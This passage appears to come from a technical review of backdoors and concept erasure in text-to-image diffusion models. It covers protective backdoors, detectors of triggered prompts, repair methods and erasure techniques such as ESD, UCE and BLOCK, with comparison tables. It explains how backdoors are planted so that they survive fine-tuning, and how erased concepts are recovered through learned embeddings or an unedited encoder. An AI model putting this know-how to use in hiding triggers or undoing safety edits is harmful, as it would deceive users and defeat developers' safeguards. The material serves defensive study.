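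The team tested four cases (deception, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content), each with one forbidden word or phrase. Human inspectors counted a picture as a success if it did not show what the forbidden prompt asked for. The success rate was 99% to 100% with the protected embeddings and 2% to 23% with ordinary ones. Protection made permitted pictures resemble the subject slightly less, with CLIP similarity falling from 0.80 to 0.76 in the worst case.

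The protection also survived simple tampering. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the embedding, the success rate fell to about 93% at worst. Stronger noise mostly damaged the subject itself. Moving the forbidden phrase within the prompt made little difference, and "fire" alone still triggered the backdoor 99.5% of the time.

Its main weakness is that the publisher has to list every forbidden word, including synonyms. Three words at once still gave 99%, but the replacement pictures began to merge, and an alarm clock came out shaped like a teapot. The list has to stay short because a single embedding has too few numbers to store many separate pictures. Wu and colleagues also assume that the user can't learn a new embedding, which is doubtful for a famous landmark because textual inversion needs only a handful of photographs.

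*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) puts the protection into the base model instead. A company that receives a request to protect someone's face plants a backdoor in the model before releasing it. If a user later fine-tunes the model on photographs of that person, the fine-tuned model draws Superman, an empty background or a warning mark. If the user fine-tunes it on other photographs, the training removes the backdoor and personalisation works normally.

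It is hard to make the backdoor survive when the user trains on the protected pictures, so PersGuard includes that training objective when it plants the backdoor. The model then already fits the protected pictures, and further training on them changes its weights relatively little. Liu and colleagues used DINO, an image-recognition network, to score how closely the personalised images resembled the protected subject, where 1 means identical. The version that substitutes another object lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.30. Earlier backdoor methods, adapted to the same task, lost most of their effect during fine-tuning and scored between 0.66 and 0.81. General image quality fell only slightly, with FID rising from 12.4 to 13.2.

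These results depend on the protector knowing the photographs, the made-up name and the wording that the user will choose. When the user chose a different name and wording, the score rose to 0.78, which is hardly any protection. Planting the backdoor with a range of names and wordings lowered the score to 0.53. With photographs that the protector had never seen, it was 0.56. The protection was also weaker against textual inversion (0.66), which doesn't retrain the weights where the backdoor is. Users can avoid PersGuard by starting from an unprotected model, and unprotected copies of older Stable Diffusion models are already in circulation.

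A protective backdoor can still deceive people. A user who gets a teapot instead of what they asked for may think the file is broken, and a company that can secretly block one face can block others for worse reasons. Liu and colleagues call for verified requests and public disclosure. They also want future versions of the backdoor to resist detection and removal, but that resistance would be just as useful to an attacker.

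### Detecting a triggered prompt

A user who downloads a model from a stranger doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger might be. Most defences therefore check each prompt as it arrives.

The simplest defense rewords the prompt by replacing words with synonyms, reordering them or paraphrasing the whole sentence. If a rewording with the same meaning gives a completely different picture, the original prompt is suspicious. This should work well when the trigger is a Cyrillic letter or an invisible character, because a paraphrase would normally drop it. It works less well when the trigger is natural language, as Li and colleagues note, because a paraphrase of "a beautiful dog on a beach" may well keep "beautiful dog".

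UFID, an earlier defence, generates pictures from several variants of a prompt and compares them. The pictures should vary unless the prompt contains a trigger, in which case they keep showing the backdoor's target. In tests by Li and colleagues, UFID was right 99.8% of the time against VillanDiffusion, whose target tends to take over the whole picture. Against four other attacks it was right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

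#### Scaling cross-attention

The defence that Li and colleagues propose, SET, disturbs the model slightly and measures its response. It multiplies the cross-attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V,\qquad S=\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d},\qquad D(\lambda)=\mathrm{MSE}(R^{\lambda},R^{1})$$

Here $R^1$ is the layer's normal output, and $D$ is the mean squared difference that the scaling makes. If a patch has scores of 2 and 1 for two words, the normal weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With $\lambda=0.3$ they become 0.57 and 0.43, and with $\lambda=7$ the first word gets almost all the weight.

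Clean and triggered prompts respond differently to this scaling, but the direction of the difference depends on the attack. SET therefore has to learn what a normal response looks like rather than flag large responses. It records $D$ for five values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 20, in several layers and over the first five denoising steps. A small network compresses these numbers into a point. SET trains the network on 1,000 clean prompts so that most of their points fall inside a sphere, then flags any prompt whose point falls outside it.

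The team also gives a mathematical argument for the method. For $\lambda$ close to 1, the average response grows in proportion to $(\lambda-1)^2$, so clean and triggered prompts separate whenever their constants of proportionality differ. But SET uses values of $\lambda$ far from 1, where this result doesn't apply, and the support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

SET correctly classified 97% to 99% of prompts against Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, but only 65% against EvilEdit and IBA. Its AUC for IBA was still 0.93. AUC measures how well the scores rank triggered prompts above clean ones, regardless of the threshold, so SET's scores separated the two groups fairly well but its learned boundary was in the wrong place. A better threshold might fix much of this, though finding one would probably require examples of triggered prompts, which the defender doesn't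 have in practice.

#### Checking the noise predictions

Wang and colleagues designed their detector for an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights. The service provider hands over a log of the denoiser's noise predictions, which the model computes anyway. The detector, TNC-Detect, compares each prediction with the one before and flags the prompt if the difference at any step $t$ is too large:

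$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})>\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

The values $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of this difference over 500 clean prompts. The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least. A fixed multiplier of 3 caused false alarms in the later steps, while a fixed 6 missed backdoors in the early ones.

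TNC-Detect classified 86% of prompts correctly on average across five attack set-ups, compared with 75% for NaviT2I, the best older method tested. NaviT2I masks each word in turn and looks for unusually large changes in the network's activations at the start of generation. It did little better than guessing against a DreamBooth backdoor, whose effects mostly appear in the middle or later steps. TNC-Detect reached 75% on that attack and 74% on EvilEdit. It needs only about eight denoising steps per prompt on average, whereas UFID needs 200.

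#### Learning how normal denoising proceeds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, built NDDL, which also learns from clean prompts alone but predicts how each step should follow from the last. It summarises every denoising step as a list of numbers, $r_t$, that describes the attention weights, the latent and the predicted noise. For example, the list records how concentrated the attention is and how much the latent has just changed. A small network $h$ then predicts the next list, and NDDL measures the error:

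$$\hat r_{t+1}=r_t+h(r_t,t),\qquad E_t=\frac1n\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score $s(p)$, because an average over the whole run would dilute a brief deviation. It flags prompts that score well above the usual range for clean ones.

To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word $w_i$ in turn with filler words $v$ such as "the" or "with" and calculates how far the score falls:

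$$c_i=s(p)-\mathrm{median}_v\; s\big(p^{(i\to v)}\big)$$

A large drop means the word was causing the abnormal behaviour. Using the median of several fillers prevents one badly chosen filler from distorting the result.

The three kinds of information work much better together than alone. On BadT2I, NDDL was right for 99% of prompts with all three, but for only 64% with attention alone and 59% with noise alone. TNC-Detect was right over 90% of the time on the same attack using only noise predictions, so the noise contains enough information if the detector summarises it well. The middle denoising steps were the most useful to NDDL, because the trigger has had little effect early on and clean prompts vary more late in the process.

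### How the detectors compare

NDDL's developers published the broadest of these comparisons in September 2026. They compared NDDL with four earlier defences against five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. T2IShield looks for triggers that make the attention maps of all the words in a prompt resemble one another. STEDF looks for unusual patterns across the model's layers and steps. The same researchers developed STEDF and STEBA, one of the five attacks. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each defence classified correctly.

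| Defence | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 52.7 |
| T2IShield | 84.8 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| NaviT2I | 96.3 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| STEDF | 99.3 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 89.3 |
| NDDL | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 |

NDDL and STEDF scored nearly the same on the first three attacks, and NDDL's clearest advantage was on STEBA. The pattern was similar on SDXL, where NDDL scored 97% to 99% on every attack and STEDF fell to 83% on STEBA.

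NDDL was also the best at finding the trigger. It identified every word of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-word trigger, 98.5% with a trigger of several words, 96.0% with a special character and 89.2% with a whole sentence. For whole-sentence triggers, NaviT2I reached 81.5% and T2IShield 73.8%. A list of triggers is more useful than a warning because the user can look them up in the documentation. For the watercolour adapter, the list would contain "inkfern", and the user would find the explanation on the download page.

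All three defences tested did worse on diffusion transformers. Against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL classified 91.2% of prompts correctly, NaviT2I 83.8% and UFID 42.2%. NDDL found the complete trigger in 87.5% of cases. On PixArt-α the three scored 92.3%, 85.5% and 52.5%. These tests covered far fewer attacks and left out STEDF and T2IShield, so they give only a rough idea of how well the defences work on newer models.

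Other studies give much lower figures for the same defences. NaviT2I classified 94.8% of EvilEdit prompts correctly in the September comparison, but 63.4% in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 61.2% in the SET tests. T2IShield fell from 85% to around 50%. The other two teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from a standard image collection, while the September tests used version 1.5 and prompts from real users. It isn't clear why these differences should matter so much. In all three studies, the defence with the best average was built by the study's own authors.

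The September comparison also leaves out SET, TNC-Detect and IBA. IBA is the hardest attack for most detectors in the SET tests, where NaviT2I scored only 52%. NDDL's high scores therefore do not show that it can detect a trigger made of sentence structure. Replacing one word at a time with a filler may also be a poor way to find such a trigger, because it does not depend on any single word.

Even 98% accuracy would cause problems for a busy service. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the detector correctly classifies 98% of triggered prompts and 98% of clean ones. Out of a million prompts, it would catch 980 of the 1,000 triggered ones but also flag nearly 20,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. A service could run a second check on the flagged prompts, but it couldn't sensibly block them all.

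### Repairing the model

A flag lets the user discard one picture, but the backdoor stays in the weights. Only some defences go on to remove it.

| Defence | What it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | The prompt text | May break the trigger for one picture |
| UFID | Prompts and pictures | Flags a prompt |
| SET, STEDF | The model's internal values | Flags a prompt |
| TNC-Detect | A log of noise predictions | Flags a prompt and the affected steps |
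| NaviT2I, NDDL | The model's internal values | Flags a prompt and finds the trigger |
| T2IShield | Attention maps and weights | Flags a prompt, finds the trigger and edits the weights |
| SAU, SKD-CAG | The weights and the known trigger | Repairs the model |
| TNC-Detox | The weights, a flagged prompt and a second model | Repairs the model |

If the defender knows the trigger, the model can unlearn it. SKD-CAG, as Wang and colleagues describe it, uses the backdoored model as its own teacher. A frozen copy receives the prompt without the trigger and behaves normally. The copy under repair receives the same prompt with the trigger, and training pushes its noise predictions towards those of the frozen copy:

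$$\min_\theta\ \lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_{p\oplus\tau})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,C_p)\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the frozen weights and $C_p$ is the prompt embedding of $p$. SKD-CAG aligns the attention maps in the same way. SAU, the other unlearning method, compares the attention patterns of clean and triggered prompts.

Both methods depend on the right trigger. If the defender picks the wrong words, the repair may damage a harmless concept and leave the backdoor in place. Wang and colleagues also warn about attacks that replace one object with another. If "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, cutting the link between the phrase and the zebra doesn't restore the dog. They tested this by using UCE, a method for editing concepts out of a model's weights, to redirect the trigger to an empty prompt. EvilEdit's success rate fell from 47% to under 1%, but the FID for ordinary prompts rose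 from 36 to 112, which means the repair badly damaged the model.

Their own repair method, TNC-Detox, doesn't need to know which words are the trigger. It starts from one flagged prompt, and a language model writes 100 longer versions that add details but keep all the original words, so the trigger must still be in there somewhere. A second model, which doesn't have this backdoor, draws a clean picture for each version, and the suspect model draws its own. The software then retrains the suspect model on

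$$L=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{ref}},t,C)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\lambda\cos\!\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{ref}},t,C),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{bad}},t,C)\big)$$

where $x^{\text{ref}}$ is the clean picture, $x^{\text{bad}}$ is the backdoored one, and $\lambda$ now sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary training loss, and it teaches the model to draw the clean picture for the triggered prompt. The second pushes the noise predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the path to the backdoored one. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where TNC-Detect found the anomaly.

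Across four attack set-ups on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. Spreading the same amount of training over all the steps reduced it only to 29.7%. The average FID for ordinary prompts hardly changed (42.9 before, 42.4 after), but only because a large improvement for the DreamBooth backdoor offset worse scores in the other three set-ups, such as a rise from 36 to 44 for EvilEdit. The DreamBooth backdoor had itself damaged ordinary pictures, so the repair could improve them.

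TNC-Detox can repair only a backdoor that someone has already set off and noticed. A model may contain a second trigger that no user has typed yet, and repairing the first would probably leave the second in place. The method also needs a reference model that draws the flagged prompt correctly. The reference can be an older model, and Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to repair SDXL.

A backdoored adapter such as MasqLoRA is much easier to remove, because a user who suspects it can unload the file, unless someone has already merged it into the base model's weights.

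## Erasing a concept from the model

Erasure edits a trained model so that it no longer depicts a concept when asked. A developer might erase a painter's style after a complaint, or nudity before releasing a model's weights. Erasure takes far less computation than removing the unwanted images from the training data and training again. Stability AI retrained this way to remove explicit images for Stable Diffusion 2.0, using 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the 4,703 I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Some papers, including *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025), also use "erasure" for suppressing a concept during generation.

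Erasure has two aims, removing the target and preserving everything else. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, write them as

$$\Pr_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}[x\in X_{\text{target}}]\le\delta,\qquad D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c')\,\Vert\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c')\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The left condition applies to every prompt $c$ that asks for the target, and limits the chance that the edited model $\theta$ draws a picture in $X_{\text{target}}$, the set of unwanted pictures. The right condition applies to every other prompt $c'$, and limits how far the edited model's pictures may differ from those of the original model $\theta_0$, by some measure of difference $D$. Neither condition is enough alone, since a model that draws only noise meets the left one and an untouched model meets the right one. The hard cases are prompts such as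 "a chapel", which a developer who erases churches could reasonably put under either condition.

### Training the model away from the concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues built ESD, one of the earliest erasure methods. It aims for a model in which a picture $x$ becomes less likely the more it looks like the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^\eta}$$

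Here $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$, and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)\right]$$

A denoiser's noise prediction is such a gradient up to a scaling factor, so each term corresponds to a prediction that the original model can already make. This leads to the training loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets out in full:

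$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,C)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

The inner bracket is the change that the prompt makes to the model's prediction, which classifier-free guidance amplifies. ESD trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction, which builds negative guidance into the weights. The method needs no pictures of churches, because the model being trained generates partly denoised images for the word "church" and a frozen copy of the original model supplies the two predictions on the right.

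How widely the erasure applies depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x changes only cross-attention, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the denoiser and acts even when the prompt doesn't mention the concept. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed parts of his style from other painters' work, so Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity.

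Thirteen participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, and ESD-x reduced this to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt. For nudity, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. A higher $\eta$ removes more nudity but does more damage to images of ordinary objects. At $\eta=1$, nudity detections fell by 83% and a classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects fell by 7%. At $\eta=10$, they fell by 92% and 34%.

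Whole classes of object were harder to erase. After ESD-u erased "church", a classifier still found a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%. The method had often removed the crosses but left the building. The loss pushes the prediction away from churches but doesn't specify what should replace them. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring which other concepts are close in meaning to the target.

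### Rewriting attention in one step

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, specify the replacement directly. Their method, UCE, gives the target the attention keys and values of an anchor concept, such as "art" in place of a painter's name. Let $W_0$ be the original key or value matrix in a cross-attention layer, $c_i$ the embedding of a target, $c_i^*$ the embedding of its anchor, and $c_j$ the embedding of a concept to preserve. UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that solves

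$$\min_W\ \sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum redirects each target to its anchor's old output, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i(Wc_i-W_0c_i^*)c_i^\top+\sum_j(Wc_j-W_0c_j)c_j^\top=0$$

Moving every term with $W$ to one side gives the answer without any training:

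$$W=\Big(\sum_iW_0c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_jW_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_ic_ic_i^\top+\sum_jc_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. Implementations therefore usually add a small penalty on changes to $W$. The penalty makes the matrix invertible and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes, helps preserve other concepts.

A small example shows what the edit does. Suppose embeddings have three numbers and outputs have two, the first for church features and the second for those of a plain building. "Church" is (1, 0, 0), the anchor "building" is (0, 1, 0), and "a steepled house of worship" is (0, 0, 1). The original matrix has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so "church" gives (1, 0) and "building" gives (0, 1). The developer redirects "church" to (0, 1) and lists the other two inputs as concepts to preserve. The matrix that UCE has to invert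 is then the identity, and the formula gives

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

"Church" now gives (0, 1), exactly like "building". But a neighbour such as "chapel", at (0.6, 0.8, 0), also moves, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), although the edit wasn't meant to change it. It now has no church features and stronger building features than "building" itself. Meanwhile, "a steepled house of worship" still gives (1, 0), the output that "church" used to give, and the later layers can still draw a church whenever they receive it. Taking that phrase off the list and relying on the small penalty wouldn't help, because nothing in the objective links the phrase to the target.

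On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE did much better than ESD-u on most classes. The table gives the share of pictures the classifier labelled correctly for some of the ten classes tested, and the average across all ten.

| Erased class | Erased class: original | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine classes: original | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 78.7% | 71.6% | 80.2% |
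| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 77.4% | 51.5% | 78.7% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 49.4% | 77.0% |
| Average of ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

These classes have little in common, so the right-hand columns would not show damage to chapels. The ESD tests also used prompts that name the class, such as "an image of a church". If the UCE tests did the same, they favoured a method that redirects the name.

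An edit takes less than a minute and can cover many concepts, but not an unlimited number. Gandikota and colleagues erased some of a set of 1,000 artists while preserving the rest. After 100 erasures, the CLIP score on ordinary captions had fallen only from 31.3 to 30.1. After 500 it was 21.1, and after all 1,000 it was 16.8, about what Yi and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no prompt. The ordinary captions did not mention any of these artists, so the edits had damaged the layers' general ability to process text.

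### What should take the concept's place

The choice of anchor affects which other concepts the model gets worse at depicting. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment). They erased one class at a time by redirecting it to an empty prompt, then generated 500 pictures of every class and counted how many a classifier still recognised.

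Erasing a concept mostly damaged similar ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing the other four dog breeds and left nearly everything else intact. The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "oboe", which got worse whatever the team erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model already draws poorly may be the easiest to lose. The effects also weren't symmetrical, since erasing one concept could harm a similar one more than the reverse.

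The team then tried seven anchors for the same target. A synonym damaged other classes least but also erased the target least effectively. Unrelated anchors were no better than an empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, closely related concepts preserved the other classes best, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck. This makes sense because replacing a concept with a similar one needs only a small change to the weights.

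Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called AGE. For a target $c_e$ it searches for the anchor $c_t$ that makes the following loss as large as possible, while training the weights to make it as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\max_{c_t}\ \lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_t)\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the target and anchor look different, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit disturbs the anchor, which typically happens with close neighbours of the target. The search therefore selects concepts that are close to the target but distinct from it, and the training then protects them.

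An erasure can still fail its purpose if the anchor is too close to the erased concept. In the ESD user study, real works by a similar artist scored 3.16, almost the same as Stable Diffusion's imitations at 3.21. A painter whose name now produces a similar artist's style might therefore feel that little had changed. If the English springer is replaced with another spaniel, the erasure would pass a test by a classifier that can distinguish the two breeds, but most people would still see a spaniel.

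### From single vectors to subspaces

The developer in the worked example could try to protect "chapel" by adding it to the list of preserved concepts. UCE then has four requirements that it can't meet together, so it finds the best compromise. "Church" ends up at (0.18, 0.82), "chapel" at (0.3, 1.1) and "building" at (0.24, 0.76). "Church" is now incompletely erased, "chapel" is still wrong, and "building" has acquired some church features.

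Zhang and colleagues proved that this is a general problem with least-squares edits. When a preserved concept overlaps with the target, the edit moves it by at least a fixed fraction of the distance that it moves the target, and the fraction grows with the overlap. Their remedy forbids any change to the preserved concepts. If the columns of $C_{\text{pres}}$ are the preserved embeddings, the change $\Delta W$ must satisfy

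$$\Delta W\,C_{\text{pres}}=0$$

In the example, protecting "chapel" and "a steepled house of worship" in this way allows a perfect edit of "church", to (0, 1), while "chapel" stays at (0.6, 0.8). But "building" is no longer protected, and it moves to (0.75, 0.25), which is mostly church. If the developer also protects "building", the three protected embeddings span the whole space and no edit is possible. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room for edits, but every protected concept uses some of it.

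Zhang and colleagues also compute the anchor by projection, keeping only the part of the target's embedding that lies in the subspace spanned by a set of safe concepts. The edit therefore moves the target a shorter distance. The procedure takes seconds and also works on FLUX.

*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) treats the target concept as a subspace, because many different embeddings can produce it. The team used textual inversion to learn a set of embeddings for a concept. Erasing one at random also erased the others, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to it. They then ran textual inversion on the erased model and found a new embedding that produced the concept, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones. When they repeated the cycle, three such embeddings were enough to span a subspace close to any further ones. Erasing two of them together left the concept recoverable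 in 85% of attempts, while erasing three reduced this to 3%.

A method based on this finding has to move a whole subspace, and SuMa moves it to a nearby one. When textual inversion learns an embedding for a particular cat, such as the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, its early embeddings produce an ordinary cat. SuMa uses these early embeddings as the reference and trains the cross-attention matrices to map the target's subspace onto theirs. For a garbage truck, the early embedding was at a distance of 1.05 from the final one, while the ordinary words were at 1.28. The edited model generated a semi-trailer truck instead of a garbage truck.

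Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to adding a correction to a matrix because this changes the length and direction of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment, halving all the weights in the key and value matrices hardly affected pictures of a cat. Rotating every column the same way changed what the word "cat" produced, and rotating each column differently ruined the pictures. The team therefore multiplies the original matrix $W_0$ by a single rotation $P$, so that $W=PW_0$ with $P^\top P=I$. To erase many concepts at once, they represent the targets and the anchors as two subspaces and compute the rotation from both. This erased 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

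A rotation can't merge two concepts, however, because it preserves the angle between them. In the worked example, no rotation moves the church's output to the building's while leaving the building's output unchanged, so the method can only approximate this. A rotation also destroys no information.

### Training against learned embeddings

If textual inversion can find embeddings that an erasure missed, a developer can find them first and erase them too. Methods of this kind alternate between two problems, in the notation of Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*:

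$$\text{search: }\min_{c_{\text{adv}}}L_{\text{adv}}(c_{\text{adv}};\theta),\qquad\text{erase: }\min_\theta L_{\text{era}}(\theta;c_{\text{adv}})$$

The search keeps the weights fixed and looks for an embedding $c_{\text{adv}}$ that makes the partly erased model generate the target again. The erasure step then changes the weights so that this embedding no longer produces the target.

STEREO, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, runs the search several times on successively erased models and collects the embeddings. It then goes back to the original model and erases them all together, which explains why it resists later searches well. But its final step pushes the concept away, as ESD does, instead of leading it to a chosen anchor, and it pushes away a larger region of the embedding space. Nguyen and colleagues report an FID nearly twice that of ordinary erasure methods. Other tests, on Van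 Gogh's style, found a much smaller rise, from 14.0 to 15.8. The choice of concepts may explain part of the difference, because Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on narrow ones such as individual characters. FID on everyday captions could also miss the worst of the damage. According to Bui and colleagues, this falls on concepts close to the erased one, and few everyday captions mention Post-Impressionist painters.

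The search is slow because each step needs noise predictions for several images and noise levels. Yin and colleagues compared shortcuts on models from which ESD had only partly removed a concept. They drew pictures from the embeddings each search had found and scored how well they matched the concept. A search with 100 samples scored 26.2 on average, and one with a single sample scored 23.8. Their method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but adds a term that rewards embeddings whose encoded meaning resembles the target's:

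$$L_{\text{adv}}=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_{\text{adv}})\rVert^2+\lambda\big[1-\cos(E_0(c_{\text{tar}}),E_0(c_{\text{adv}}))\big]$$

where $E_0$ is the original text encoder and $c_{\text{tar}}$ the target. This raised the average to 24.7. Most of the gain came from Van Gogh, and for churches the score rose only from 23.95 to 24.08, against 25.23 for the full search.

S-GRACE then trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser. With $c_i$ for the embeddings found by the search and $a_j$ for related prompts written by a language model, the loss is

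$$L_{\text{era}}=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big\{1+\cos(E_0(c_{\text{tar}}),E_\theta(c_i))+\alpha\big[1-\cos(E_0(c_i),E_\theta(c_i))\big]\Big\}+\frac{\beta}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\lVert E_\theta(a_j)-E_0(a_j)\rVert^2$$

The first cosine pushes each embedding's meaning away from the target. The $\alpha$ term pulls it back towards its original meaning, so that it ends up with a similar meaning instead of an arbitrary one. The $\beta$ term holds the related prompts in place. The method takes four minutes per concept, but it protects only the related prompts that the language model listed. It also leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the erasure has no effect when someone runs that denoiser with an unedited copy of the encoder.

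### Erasure in newer models

Many of these methods assume a denoiser with separate cross-attention and a fixed prompt embedding, but FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have neither. The newer designs all have a small layer between the text encoder and the image network that converts text vectors into the format the network uses. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents BLOCK, a method that replaces this layer.

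The replacement is a transcoder, a network that imitates a layer while breaking its work into separate features. For an input vector $x$ it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad\hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $z$ is 16 times as long as $x$, but TopK sets all but its 32 largest entries to zero. Training makes $\hat y$ match the original layer's output, and because so few entries are active, each tends to represent something specific. To erase Van Gogh, BLOCK finds the entries that are active for the tokens of his name and rewrites the matching columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ so that those tokens produce the same output as an empty token. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the pooled summary of the prompt enters through a separate layer, which BLOCK also has to replace. Training the transcoder takes 10 to 100 minutes per model, after which each erasure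 takes about a second.

Kumar and colleagues tested 10 styles and 20 kinds of object, using LLaVA as the judge. They report the share of pictures in which LLaVA did not recognise the erased concept. That figure is misleading on its own, because LLaVA often fails to recognise a style in the unedited model's pictures. The table therefore shows how often LLaVA recognised the concept before and after erasure.

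| Model | Style: unedited | UCE | BLOCK | Object: unedited | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62% | 38% | 30% | 94% | 16% | 32% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32% | 33% | 11% | 95% | 13% | 7% |
| Infinity-2B | 39% | 31% | 13% | 96% | 28% | 9% |
| Infinity-8B | 63% | 23% | 15% | 96% | 25% | 10% |

UCE had no measurable effect on styles in FLUX, despite its reported removal score of 67%. BLOCK worked in every case, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 it left nearly a third of both styles and objects recognisable, and UCE removed objects better there. BLOCK more consistently outperformed UCE at preserving other concepts. After BLOCK erased one object from Stable Diffusion 3.5, LLaVA recognised 93% of the others, compared with 82% after UCE. In Infinity-8B the figures were 96% and 69%.

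Differences of a few points mean little in these tests. Recognition of the remaining styles rose after erasure in all four models, by five points in Stable Diffusion 3.5, even though erasing one style is unlikely to improve the others. BLOCK also works less well on styles missing from the transcoder's training data. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder on five of the ten styles in Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK removed those five 71% of the time and the other five 53% of the time. The unedited model would already have scored about 38% by the same measure.

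### Can an erasure persist in someone else's hands?

Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK as persistent and non-removable even when others hold the weights. This is partly right, because a user can leave out an add-on module or a guidance term but can't run the network without the layer that BLOCK replaces. Swapping in a different copy of the text encoder doesn't undo the erasure either.

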